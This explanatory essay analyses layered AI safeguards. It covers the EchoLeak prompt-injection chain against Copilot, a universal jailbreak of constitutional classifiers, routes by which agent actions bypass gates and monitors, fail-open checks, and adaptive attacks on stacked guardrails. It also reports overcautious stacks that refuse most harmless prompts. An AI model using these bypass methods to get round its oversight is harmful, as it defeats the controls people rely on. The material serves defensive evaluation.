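In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* cites the testing record of the first-generation classifiers, so the result may not apply to the system with the probe. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries. A check that examines one exchange at a time cannot detect that pattern, and UK AISI recommends monitoring many interactions together.

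Anthropic has since changed its classifiers several times. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model. Amazon researchers had found a narrower method that got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. A month later FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four companies' models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

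The 0.05% flag rate is also out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and later narrowed it. Pogorelec's (2026) *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

### EchoLeak

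Anthropic's two original classifiers shared a weakness, whereas the EchoLeak attack of 2025 exploited separate weaknesses in three controls. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a user's email and files much as the office assistant does. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot about something confidential and Copilot retrieved that email along with the company's files, the instructions could make its answer send confidential data to the attacker's server.

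Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public reports. It got past these controls:

- **An injection classifier** checked incoming text. It missed instructions worded like an ordinary business request to a human reader.
- **A link filter** removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised one way of writing a link but not another.
- **A browser policy** allowed the chat window to load material only from approved addresses. One approved service would pass requests on to addresses that were not approved.

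The first control was a trained classifier, the second a fixed pattern and the third a permission. They worked at different positions, and fixing the gap in one would have left the gaps in the other two. By the standards of the earlier sections, the controls were well chosen.

The controls made the attack harder. With just the first two gaps, an attacker could get data out of the company only if the user clicked a link. The browser policy blocked the first automatic version, so the researchers at the security company Aim Security who discovered EchoLeak had to find a third gap. But the timeline in Reddy and Gujral puts all of this work in January 2025, so three different controls delayed a skilled team by a month at most. Aim Security told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May, before anyone published the details. Microsoft reported no evidence that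 attackers had used EchoLeak.

This attack would still have been possible if the controls' failure rates were independent, because those rates apply to attacks made without regard to the defences. Someone who has found one gap in each of the three controls can exploit all three gaps in the same attack, and it will work until somebody closes one of them.

The link filter failed because its pattern was incomplete. A more careful filter could have caught the link, because the outside address and the attached company data were both in the answer. The injection classifier's gap was harder to close, because a colleague might use the same words to ask for project files.

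### Limiting what the assistant can read

None of the three controls restricted which sources Copilot could combine, so a stranger's instructions and the company's confidential files could end up in the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral propose separating sources by how much the company trusts them. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only if the user explicitly asked for it.

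Under that rule, a question about an internal project would never bring in the attacker's email, so the model would not receive the hidden instructions, however they were worded. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak then "fails by design". However, their table of defences marks this control as stopping the email from steering Copilot but failing against the automatic leak at the end. They ran no experiments, so both judgements are theoretical.

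Like the rule of thumb about dropping a model's privileges, this default would stop the office assistant from comparing the invoice with the contract. An exception for explicit requests would let the hidden instruction reach the model. But if the exception covered only the two documents the employee had named, the attacker could steal only that contract, not the whole folder. Protecting the contract would still require the link filter and the browser policy.

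*MAS-Guard* reports results for a related method, FIDES, which keeps untrusted material away from the part of the agent that plans what to do. The planner instead gets a reference to the material and can ask questions about it in a closed-off environment. With GPT-5.6 Terra, FIDES cut the attack success rate from 24.0% to 1.2% on a benchmark where malicious instructions spread between agents, and from 23.1% to zero on one that measures leaks of private information.

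But on Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attack success rate fell only from 44.6% to 39.3%. Some ASB attacks put instructions in the user's own prompt or in the agent's memory, which may be why separating outside data helped so little. FIDES also made agents worse at harmless tasks, and their overall success fell below the minimum that *MAS-Guard* set.

### One judge with different evidence

*MAS-Guard*, a paper from Oracle researchers, also measures what each part of its system contributes by switching parts on and off. The experiment is unusually relevant to how a check's position affects what it catches, because the local checks and the system-wide semantic checks use the same language model, Google's Gemma 4. Any difference in what they catch must come from the evidence and instructions they receive.

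The local checks run inside an agent. They look for injected instructions in user prompts and tool results, and compare proposed actions with what the user wanted. The semantic checks run on messages between users and agents or between agents. They compare each message with a written description of the agent's role and the topics it may handle. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra.

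| Benchmark | No guardrails | Local checks | Semantic checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB: malicious tool use | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 14.2% |
| OverThink: wasted reasoning | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| ACIArena: instructions spreading between agents | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| AgentLeak: private data | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| TAMAS: attacks on groups of agents | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
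| All six benchmarks | 27.1% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 5.1% |

(The sixth benchmark, OmniLeak, had almost no successful attacks even without guardrails.)

On ASB, the local checks let through 15.0% of attacks and the semantic checks 36.6%. The semantic checks did better on ACIArena, where the local checks made almost no difference. Neither is better in general. The local checks do better in the overall row mainly because about a third of all the attacks come from OverThink. Without OverThink, 12% of attacks succeeded against the local checks and 15% against the semantic ones.

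In one TAMAS case, an agent's task was to prepare a quiz for one student, but a request expanded this to accessing every student's records. The local checks allowed the request, but the semantic check blocked it because it went beyond the role the developers had written for the agent. A check may need information about the agent's job to detect a problem with an action that looks reasonable by itself.

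Using both kinds of check helped most on AgentLeak, though perhaps less than independent checks would have. The local checks alone failed to stop 44% of the attacks that had worked without guardrails, and the semantic checks alone failed to stop 25%. If the two kinds of check had failed independently, 11% of those attacks would have survived both, or 2.5% of all attacks. In fact, 4.4% of all attacks did, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. This comparison is rough because an agent may respond differently each time it runs.

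The system also has a rule layer, which checks whether messages follow permitted routes, use permitted formats and stay within each agent's listed capabilities. By itself, it reduced the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%, and adding it to the other two checks reduced the rate from 5.1% to 4.8%. In the student-records case, the message used a permitted route and format, so it didn't break the rules. Yang's rule layer helped far more when combined with LLM judges, but it inspected the text of the proposed commands, which contained the harm.

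These results may be somewhat better than a new application would get. An AI system wrote the role descriptions after seeing sample cases from the public benchmarks, although the final tests excluded those samples. The local and semantic checks also had different instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the evidence alone.

Developers can't always choose where to place guardrails. When one of the agents is another company's service, they usually can't run checks inside it. They can inspect the messages it exchanges with the rest of the system, but any tool it uses internally acts before their guardrails receive anything.

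## Actions that never reach a control

A company can have similar gaps in an agent it runs itself. Suppose the office assistant can also write and run short scripts to add up spreadsheet columns. A tool gate checks every email the assistant proposes. A script that opens its own network connection could send out the contracts folder without using the mail tool, so the gate would not check it.

The gate's accuracy makes no difference to such an action. If a share c of harmful actions reaches a check, and the check misses a share m of those, the share that gets through is

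(1 − c) + c·m.

If 80% of harmful actions go through the gate and it misses 1% of those, then 20.8% of all harmful actions go unstopped (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01). Cutting the gate's miss rate to 0.1% would lower this only to 20.08%. Testing the gate on emails would measure only that miss rate, and would not reveal the 20% of harmful actions that bypass the gate.

### Checked, prevented and unchecked

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of an agent's actions a control receives. It distinguishes these outcomes:

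- A checked action crosses a point where a control decides whether to allow it.
- A prevented action runs into some other barrier, such as a network setting that blocks all direct connections.
- An unchecked action takes effect without meeting either. Toyoda and colleagues call it "bypassed", though nobody need have tried to get around anything.

A control can wrongly allow an action that it checks, and developers may open a route around a barrier when it gets in the way of legitimate work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* describes a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report. Putting it in a sandbox with no network connection stopped every attack in the main tests, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. The researchers then let software outside the sandbox send requests to an approved address. The uploads worked again, but so did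 attacks that added a secret to a request for that address. These attacks went around the sandbox rather than breaking it, and the rule on the new route checked only the destination.

A further check on the contents looked for whole lines copied from sensitive files and allowed all the harmless uploads. Two attacks still got past it by sending a secret without the rest of its line. The study is small and used a single model, but it measured harm by what reached the destination, which is better evidence than the controls' own logs.

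### Fifteen paths and eight arrangements

A harness is the software that runs a model's tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect through a harness, including calls to tool servers, programs the harness starts, direct network connections and work handed to another agent. They based the list on real harnesses, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates, so it may not be complete.

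They then worked out which paths a control would check in each of eight arrangements. The last puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network.

| Arrangement | What the control receives | Paths checked |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | Full tool requests | 1 |
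| Same gateway, direct connections blocked | Full tool requests | 1, plus 1 prevented |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | Full tool requests | 3, plus 1 prevented |
| Harness's own permission checks | Tool name, values and session | 5 |
| Permission checks plus an HTTP gateway | Both of the above | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Values passed to the tool | 5 |
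| Control in the kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

(The counts leave out paths whose outcome depends on how a developer connects the parts.)

A gateway is a program between the harness and the tool servers. It receives each request in full, because the harness has to specify what the tool server should do, but it receives only the requests that the harness sends through it. A control in the kernel covers far more paths, because a program has to use the kernel for almost anything it does outside its own memory. But the kernel receives a request as a series of basic operations, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. Its record doesn't show which tool call caused an operation or what the data mean, and it includes operations by unrelated programs. If the assistant emailed the contract to the wrong Maria, the record might show only a connection to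 the company's usual mail server.

Five paths bypass every arrangement below the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own code performs directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on
- jobs that the harness gives to a scheduler or another system service
- programs that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended
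- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

Even a kernel control covers the scheduled jobs only if it monitors the operations they eventually perform. A developer can use the list to start what *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) calls an "unmediated-path audit", which lists every way an agent could affect something outside its boundary. *UPA* points out that even a rule to deny everything by default has no effect on an operation that never reaches the point where the software applies the rule. If the office assistant never needs to schedule jobs, the simplest fix may be to remove its access to the scheduler.

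One of guardscope's examples looks wrong. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file-editing tools as a case of the harness acting directly, where the model makes a tool call but the harness's own checks cannot inspect the operation. But according to Anthropic's documentation, developers can attach checks called hooks to tool calls, including calls to those file-editing tools. Actions can still easily go unchecked. Claude Code has more than one tool that can start shell commands, and a hook attached to the main one covers commands from the Monitor tool only in version 2.1.314 or later. A hook whose pattern names a tool server but omits the final wildcard matches none of that server's tools, so it never runs.

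Combining controls below the kernel can add coverage. By Toyoda and colleagues' own analysis, adding a block on direct connections to the permission checks would close a path that those checks leave open. They conclude that combining these controls provides more information but no more coverage, which is true of the five paths but not in general. Adding an HTTP gateway to the permission checks, for example, leaves the count at five.

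### What guardscope measured

Most of the figures in the table come from analysis. The 15 actions in the experiments covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a local server, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. Of the five paths that bypass everything below the kernel, only the first was tested.

A program replayed the same actions through a real harness, without a language model. Before each run, it proposed an action that the control was supposed to deny, and started the run only after the control had refused the action and logged the refusal. Otherwise, actions could have looked unchecked only because the control was still starting up. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Toyoda and colleagues compared the sensor's record with the control's log and, for each logged denial, confirmed that the sensor had found no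 trace of the action.

Permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and using credentials, took effect unchecked every time. ActPlane, the only kernel control tested, checked seven of those eight actions, allowing six and denying one, but checked none of the tool calls.

The analysis had predicted that a kernel control could check all four paths. Toyoda and colleagues explain that this is an upper limit and that real coverage depends on which kernel operations a product monitors. The only product they measured fell well below the limit, so the 13 in the table is a poor guide to what a developer can install today. If the results held in combination, ActPlane and the other controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but nobody ran them together. The experiments did not measure whether the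 controls made the right decisions.

### A theorem about single layers

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, puts the point about coverage in formal terms. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers, including its memory, its tools and its communication with other agents. These are parts of the system that an attacker might target, so "layer" here does not mean a guardrail. Chu calls a defence pure if its alerts depend only on data from one layer. An attack is localized to another layer if it leaves the data in every other layer unchanged in distribution, meaning that any given value is as likely as it would be without the attack. For a pure defence d and an attack a localized to a different layer,

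Pr[d alerts under a] = Pr[d alerts under no attack].

So the defence may raise a false alarm during the attack, but no more often than it would anyway.

The proof takes one step. The defence uses only its own layer's data, and the attack doesn't change those data, so the alerts can't change either. The result follows almost entirely from the definitions, especially that of a localized attack, which already includes the assumption that the defence has nothing to detect.

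That assumption fails for many attacks. Chu first gives a shorter version that only requires the attack to introduce its harmful content in a single layer, but the result doesn't follow from that alone. The hidden instruction in the printing firm's email enters through retrieved text, but it then changes the recipient in a tool call, where a gate can catch it. The version in the appendix fixes this by requiring the other layers' data to stay the same. Chu argues that most real defences are pure, which is plausible, but the result also requires attacks to be localized, and the survey itself describes dangerous attacks as often spanning several layers.

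The script that opens its own connection meets the condition for the mail gate, because the proposed emails are the same whether or not the script runs. The theorem can't be used to judge how common such cases are. Chu also infers that a rational attacker will use whichever layer has no defence. This further assumes that an attack through that layer can do what the attacker wants.

### Actions that take effect before a decision

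An action can also escape a check by happening before the check is finished. Suppose the office assistant proposes paying an invoice, which needs an employee's approval, and at the same time proposes telling the supplier that the money is on its way. If the software pauses only the payment, the message goes out while the employee is still deciding, and rejecting the payment won't undo the message.

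Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found this behaviour in all five that can ask for approval before an action, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In some frameworks, an action could also take effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout. The frameworks' documentation contains no formal guarantee against this, and Khan leaves the developers to decide whether these are bugs. An employee who clicks "reject" will still expect the whole run to have stopped.

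When live models ran unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate overstates the everyday risk, because models in more realistic customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time. However, an injected instruction could reliably produce the risky combination. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until someone decides. It blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every action goes through it.

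### Failing open and failing closed

A check may receive an action but crash or run out of time before making a decision. It fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the action is blocked.

Several large providers let their checks fail open by default. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request to Azure OpenAI completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response still has the usual success code, so developers have to look inside it for an error message. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes similar behaviour when Google's screening service, Model Armor, is unreachable, has an error or isn't available in a region. Even when it works, this integration does not screen PDFs. Failures are harder to notice in OpenAI's Guardrails. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that when a guardrail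 fails to run, the software continues and reports that the guardrail was not triggered, just as it does for harmless text. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" mode, and developers can choose a "fail-secure" mode that raises an error instead.

In Claude Code, developers can set some hooks to block an action if the hook fails. When a hook that calls a web address fails, the action continues by default, and an error from a hook that calls a tool server doesn't block the action either. Anthropic advises developers to use the permission system for firm limits because the filter that decides when a hook runs is only "best-effort".

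Providers have a good reason to fail open, because otherwise a fault in one filter could stop every application that depends on it. But an attacker may be able to cause the fault. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that hidden text in outside material could keep a guardrail reasoning without reaching a verdict, which also left other agents on the same system short of computing power. An attacker who does this may get an action through if the guardrail fails open, and can stop legitimate work if it fails closed.

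Failing closed can disrupt work even without an attack. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that blocks tool calls when its safety model is unavailable. All the agents share one queue, which limits the gateway to about 2.8 calls a second. Fifty agents that each proposed a call every ten seconds would overload it. Failing closed also doesn't help when the safety model is running but gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so that case needs a separate defence.

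A developer can make different choices for different actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a control for robots that rejects ordinary actions when its check fails but still allows a few emergency actions authorised in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. Blocking every action would be dangerous because it would also block the command to stop. The office assistant could likewise keep looking up delivery dates while its payments and outside emails waited for the check to recover. *UPA* recommends making every exception to failing closed explicit and easy to audit, so that people know about it before an outage.

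### Two layers behind one gateway

Suppose a company puts a rule layer and an LLM judge in the same gateway. If each misses 1% of the harmful calls it receives, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01%. They would look like an ideal pair in a test that included only calls that reach the gateway.

If 20% of harmful actions never go through the gateway, each layer misses 20.8% of all harmful actions, and both miss

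0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 20.008%.

Across all harmful actions, the correlation (φ) between the two layers' misses is 0.95. The layers decide in completely different ways, but they miss almost exactly the same actions because most of the actions each one misses never reach it.

Both layers also fail whenever the gateway does, which is a common-cause failure. If the gateway fails open and is down for nine hours a year, about 0.1% of the time, outages let through ten times as many calls as the two layers miss together. If it fails closed, an outage blocks every call that goes through it. Improving the rules or replacing the judge would fix neither problem. A network block outside the gateway would stop the script's direct connection even during an outage.

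*ZeroGate* (2026) recommends a simple way to test for these gaps before relying on a gate. The operator stops the gate and checks whether any other part of the system can still carry out the protected action, then tries to reach the destination directly with the agent's own credentials. If the action succeeds, either there is a route around the gate or the gate fails open. *ZeroGate* also recommends that developers exclude uncovered routes from any claim about coverage. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a system for controlling many agents at once, follows this practice by limiting its guarantee to actions that pass through the points where developers have installed the system.

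## What a stack stops when the attacker adapts to it

If a developer closes every route around the stack, each attack has to get past all the layers. The joint miss rate then gives the share of attacks that succeed, but only for the mix of attacks used to measure it, and an attacker who studies the stack will send a different mix.

If two layers each miss 10% of test attacks and fail independently, 1% of those attacks get past both. Someone who tries 100 different attacks from the same mix has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and can then reuse whatever worked. A low joint miss rate slows the attacker down, but how much depends on how quickly they can find attacks that both layers miss, which neither the joint miss rate nor φ measures.

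Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the older research on redundant programs has this limit too. Eckhardt and Lee averaged over inputs that arrive in fixed proportions. That suits radar data, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Yang's finding that a rule layer and an LLM judge shared few misses also applies only to fixed cases.

### Three questions about layers under attack

To find out whether two layers fail together under attack, a researcher might attack each one separately and compare which harmful requests succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that this experiment answers only the first of three questions:

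1. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
2. Do two layers miss the same prompt?
3. What gets through the assembled stack when the attacker works on all of it at once?

Suppose one filter blocks odd-looking text and another blocks text with a harmful meaning. An attacker can get a request past the first by writing it in fluent English, and past the second by writing it in code. Each filter would block the prompt that got past the other, so the pair would stop both prompts. But with more work, the attacker might find a fluent prompt that is vague enough to pass both filters.

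The formula for the joint miss rate applies to the second question because it requires both layers to judge the same cases, so we can't simply plug in results from separate attacks. Even a correct answer to that question covers only existing prompts, but an attacker working on the whole stack will write new ones.

### Seven safeguards on two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied all three questions with the same safeguards, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They protected two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Most of their results come from Vicuna, which they chose because it refuses less readily, and safeguards have to fail sometimes before their failures can be compared.

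They tested these seven safeguards:

- **Likelihood filter:** blocks prompts containing a stretch of text that a language model finds improbable.
- **Token-anomaly filter:** looks for unusual tokens without using a model.
- **Middle probe:** reads the protected model's activations about midway through its processing.
- **Early probe:** does the same near the start.
- **Guard model:** a version of Llama Guard that classifies both the prompt and the answer.
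- **Priming prompt:** a fixed system prompt that makes the model more inclined to refuse. (It can't block anything, so it isn't strictly a guardrail.)
- **Perturbation layer:** alters a tenth of the characters in four copies of the prompt, gets an answer to each, and returns one from the majority, whether most were refusals or not.

The researchers set the thresholds of the two filters and two probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. They then attacked each safeguard separately, using attacks tailored to how it worked, in three independent runs totaling 300 attempts per safeguard. They also attacked the model with no protection, and used the prompts developed in those attacks as the starting point for attacking the protected model.

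Finally, they repeated the tests with a second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many tries per request. The table gives the results for Vicuna. An attack counted as successful if an automated grader judged the model's answer harmful.

| Safeguard | Plain harmful prompts blocked | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
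| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 89% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early probe | 21% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Priming prompt | – | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation layer | – | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 98% | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The middle probe shows how much a fixed test can mislead. It blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording, which would put it close to the guard model, but none of them once the attack had adapted. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older type of attack that adds strange-looking text, but none of the fluent prompts that the first attack produced.

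Only the guard model and the perturbation layer clearly reduced the first attack's success rate. The guard model reduced it far more, from 74% to 3%, but the second attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with far fewer tries. The second attack reworded requests so that the guard model classified them as harmless, while it still classified the first attack's prompts as jailbreaks. An attacker who tried both would have succeeded in 21% of attempts.

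Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the guard model was still useful against the second attack because 81% of attempts failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard model accounts for little of that figure. (The head start for attacks on protected models may hide some of its benefit.)

The priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the first attack but cut the success rate of the second from 22% to 7%. The prompt and the guard model might therefore each stop attacks that the other misses, although the published results for assembled stacks don't include that pair.

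### The same requests past each layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated φ for every pair of safeguards to see whether they were vulnerable to the same requests. As a baseline, they first calculated it for each pair of the three runs against the model with no safeguard. Those runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62.

Two safeguards with no effect at all would have a φ of about 0.62. Without this baseline, a researcher might mistake that value for a shared weakness. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were above the baseline, but none clearly so, because they exceeded it by at most 0.026 and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 from one pair of runs to another.

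This means the experiment found no overlap between the layers beyond what the attack and the list of requests produced by themselves, as one would expect when five of the six safeguards in these pairs left the attack's success almost unchanged. It doesn't make the layers independent, since independence would require a φ of zero.

Most of the overlap came from differences in difficulty between requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the association. The true share may be higher, because three runs give only a rough measure of difficulty. A statistical model fitted to all the runs gave an estimate of 83%.

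The share varied across models and attacks, so other developers can't assume it applies to their systems. It was 48% for the second kind of attack on Vicuna and 34% for the first kind on Llama 2. Good protection also makes correlated failure harder to measure, because few attacks succeed. Llama 2 refused so readily that the attack succeeded on only about 15 of its 100 requests. With so few successes, the baseline φ ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, which is too unstable for a useful comparison.

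Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't show that the layers complement each other. The guard model let through 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter let through 72%. With such unequal rates, φ can't be higher than about 0.11, which is the value for that pair. Almost every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

The imperfect grading probably doesn't change the result. One of the researchers read 618 answers, mostly ones where the automated grader had been inconsistent or had declined to give a verdict. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels, so the attacks may have succeeded more often than the table shows. With the researcher's labels, the baseline became 0.59 and no pair exceeded it.

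### The same prompt past each layer

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one full run: 100 from each attack on a safeguard and 100 from the attack on the unprotected model. They then gave all 800 to every safeguard.

Four of the seven changed almost nothing. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the middle probe blocked 30. When these four didn't block a prompt, the user would have received the unprotected model's answer. The guard model, by comparison, blocked 786 of the prompts.

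The likelihood filter and the early probe work in completely different ways, but their failures matched exactly (φ = 1) because neither layer had any effect. The researchers could tell this only because they had also run the prompts through the unprotected model, whose results had a φ of 1 with each layer's. An attack designed for one layer also "transferred" easily to the other, for the same reason.

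On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so the results with and without the probe were highly correlated (φ = 0.965). The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded. A high blocking rate is therefore poor evidence that a layer adds safety, unless somebody checks how the model would have responded to the blocked prompts.

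Adapting to a safeguard can also produce prompts that work better without it. The attack on Llama 2 succeeded 15% of the time with no protection and 50% of the time through the perturbation layer. Most of the increase came from better prompts rather than from harm done by the layer. When the researchers gave the prompts from one of the runs through the layer to the unprotected model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% through the layer, and the remaining difference could be chance. The original 15% therefore understated what the attacker could do.

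### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked whole stacks. They left the guard model out of one because it had stopped so much of the first attack that they could learn little about the other six layers.

For each stack, they compared the result with a predicted value, the share of requests that had got past every layer when the layers were attacked separately. Unlike multiplying the layers' miss rates, this prediction accounts for overlap in the requests that the layers miss. The table gives the results and predictions for Vicuna.

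| Stack | Miss rates multiplied | Predicted from separate attacks | Assembled stack attacked | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle and early probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
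| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation layer | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Against the six-layer stack, 57% of attacks succeeded. Multiplying the layers' rates, which assumes the layers are independent, predicts 14%. The prediction from separate attacks, which allows for overlap, is 47%, still ten points too low. Most of the error in the 14% therefore comes from assuming independence. On Llama 2, the same six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a prediction of 1.3% from the separate attacks.

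Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to layers that interact once a developer assembles them. Chance in the attacks could explain much of it instead. Each attack fails on some requests by bad luck, and the prediction counts a request only if every separate attack succeeded. Imagine two layers that do nothing. An attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time, as it does with no protection. Two separate attacks would both succeed on only

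0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67, or 67%,

which is the earlier formula for two layers with equal miss rates. The prediction would be seven points too low without any interaction, and the gaps for the four real pairs are seven to nine points. With six separate attacks there are more chances for bad luck, so the shortfall should be larger.

The warning to developers holds under either explanation. Separate tests overstated the safety of every stack in the table, although the difference for the seven-layer stack was too small to distinguish from chance.

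No pair did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack beat its strongest layer by about seven points, though the margins of error overlap slightly. On Llama 2 it had no advantage, letting through 6.3% of attacks compared with 5.3% for the priming prompt alone. No attack succeeded against the seven-layer stack in 300 attempts on Llama 2, but the guard model alone had allowed only 1.3%.

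### What the revision changed

Yang reports a φ of 0.30 to 0.75 for this study, not 0.49 to 0.65. Yang's range matches the first version of the paper, from August 2026, which Yang cites by its original title. Alotaibi and Ahmed revised the paper in November and reversed some of its conclusions.

The first version attacked each layer in a single run and compared φ with zero. All 15 pairs were clearly above zero, so it concluded that the layers tended to fail together. The revision added the repeated runs and the baseline of 0.62, which showed that most of this agreement would appear with no layers present. It also corrected a fault in the random numbers behind the attacks. Layers that had no effect could face identical attacks, which inflated the agreement between their failures.

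The researchers originally set the layers' thresholds on the same 100 harmless prompts they used to count false refusals. When they set the thresholds on separate text, the attack's success rate against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. The revision uses only thresholds set on separate text.

The result for the six-layer stack changed most. In the first version, the attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests, although the results of the separate attacks suggested that 19% would succeed. In the revision, 57% succeeded. The original attack never found a prompt that all the input checks would accept. The revised attack starts with prompts that already work on the unprotected model, and the thresholds are now looser. These two changes probably explain much of the increase. A developer who relied on the first result would have overestimated the stack because the attack was weak.

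### How false refusals accumulate

The rate of false refusals changed much less. In both versions, the assembled stack refused more than 80% of the harmless test prompts. The revised figure for Vicuna is 83%, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests.

Part of the accumulation is simple, since every layer with a veto adds its own false refusals. If the seven safeguards refused prompts independently, the rates in the first table would give a total of

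1 − (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.74 × 0.85 × 0.61 × 0.80 × 0.74) = 0.81, or 81%.

In separate tests, 60 of the 100 prompts drew a refusal from at least one safeguard. This is lower than 81% because the safeguards refused many of the same prompts, including those the model refuses without any safeguard. Here the overlap helps, because harmless users get fewer refusals.

The whole stack refused those 60 prompts and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the perturbation layer then gives that model several damaged copies of the incoming prompt. Together they can cause a refusal where neither would alone, and a calculation from the individual refusal rates would miss such cases.

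The harmless prompts were deliberate counterparts to the harmful ones, which made the two unusually easy to confuse, so the 83% doesn't predict the rate for ordinary traffic. The middle probe, for example, blocked 26% of these harmless prompts at a threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions. On another set, designed to test excessive refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts, though the model refused 16% of them even without protection.

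The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection but added almost nothing to its refusals of harmless prompts. On its own, the guard model let through 3.0% of attempts at the first attack and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks to 2.3%, a difference of two attempts in 300, and raised refusals to 83%. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks and still refused 82% of the harmless prompts.

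### Interactions in agents

A separate study, *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), found similar drawbacks in agents that use tools. It tested 65 arrangements of 13 defences against prompt injection, from single defences to stacks of four. All the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

With no defence, 13.3% of the injections succeeded, and the agent completed 80% of its tasks when nobody attacked. One stack of four defences stopped every injection, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. The usual measure of attack success doesn't count lost tasks, so an agent that can hardly do anything looks perfectly secure. Another stack used two defences, one to mark where outside content begins and ends and one to restrict the available tools. It let through 0.4% of injections, and the agent completed 31 of the 40 tasks.

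Chen and colleagues then used attacks tailored to each complete stack, including the order of its layers. The stack of four defences and the stack of the other two each let through 8% of these attacks, and the four defences had made the agent nearly useless.

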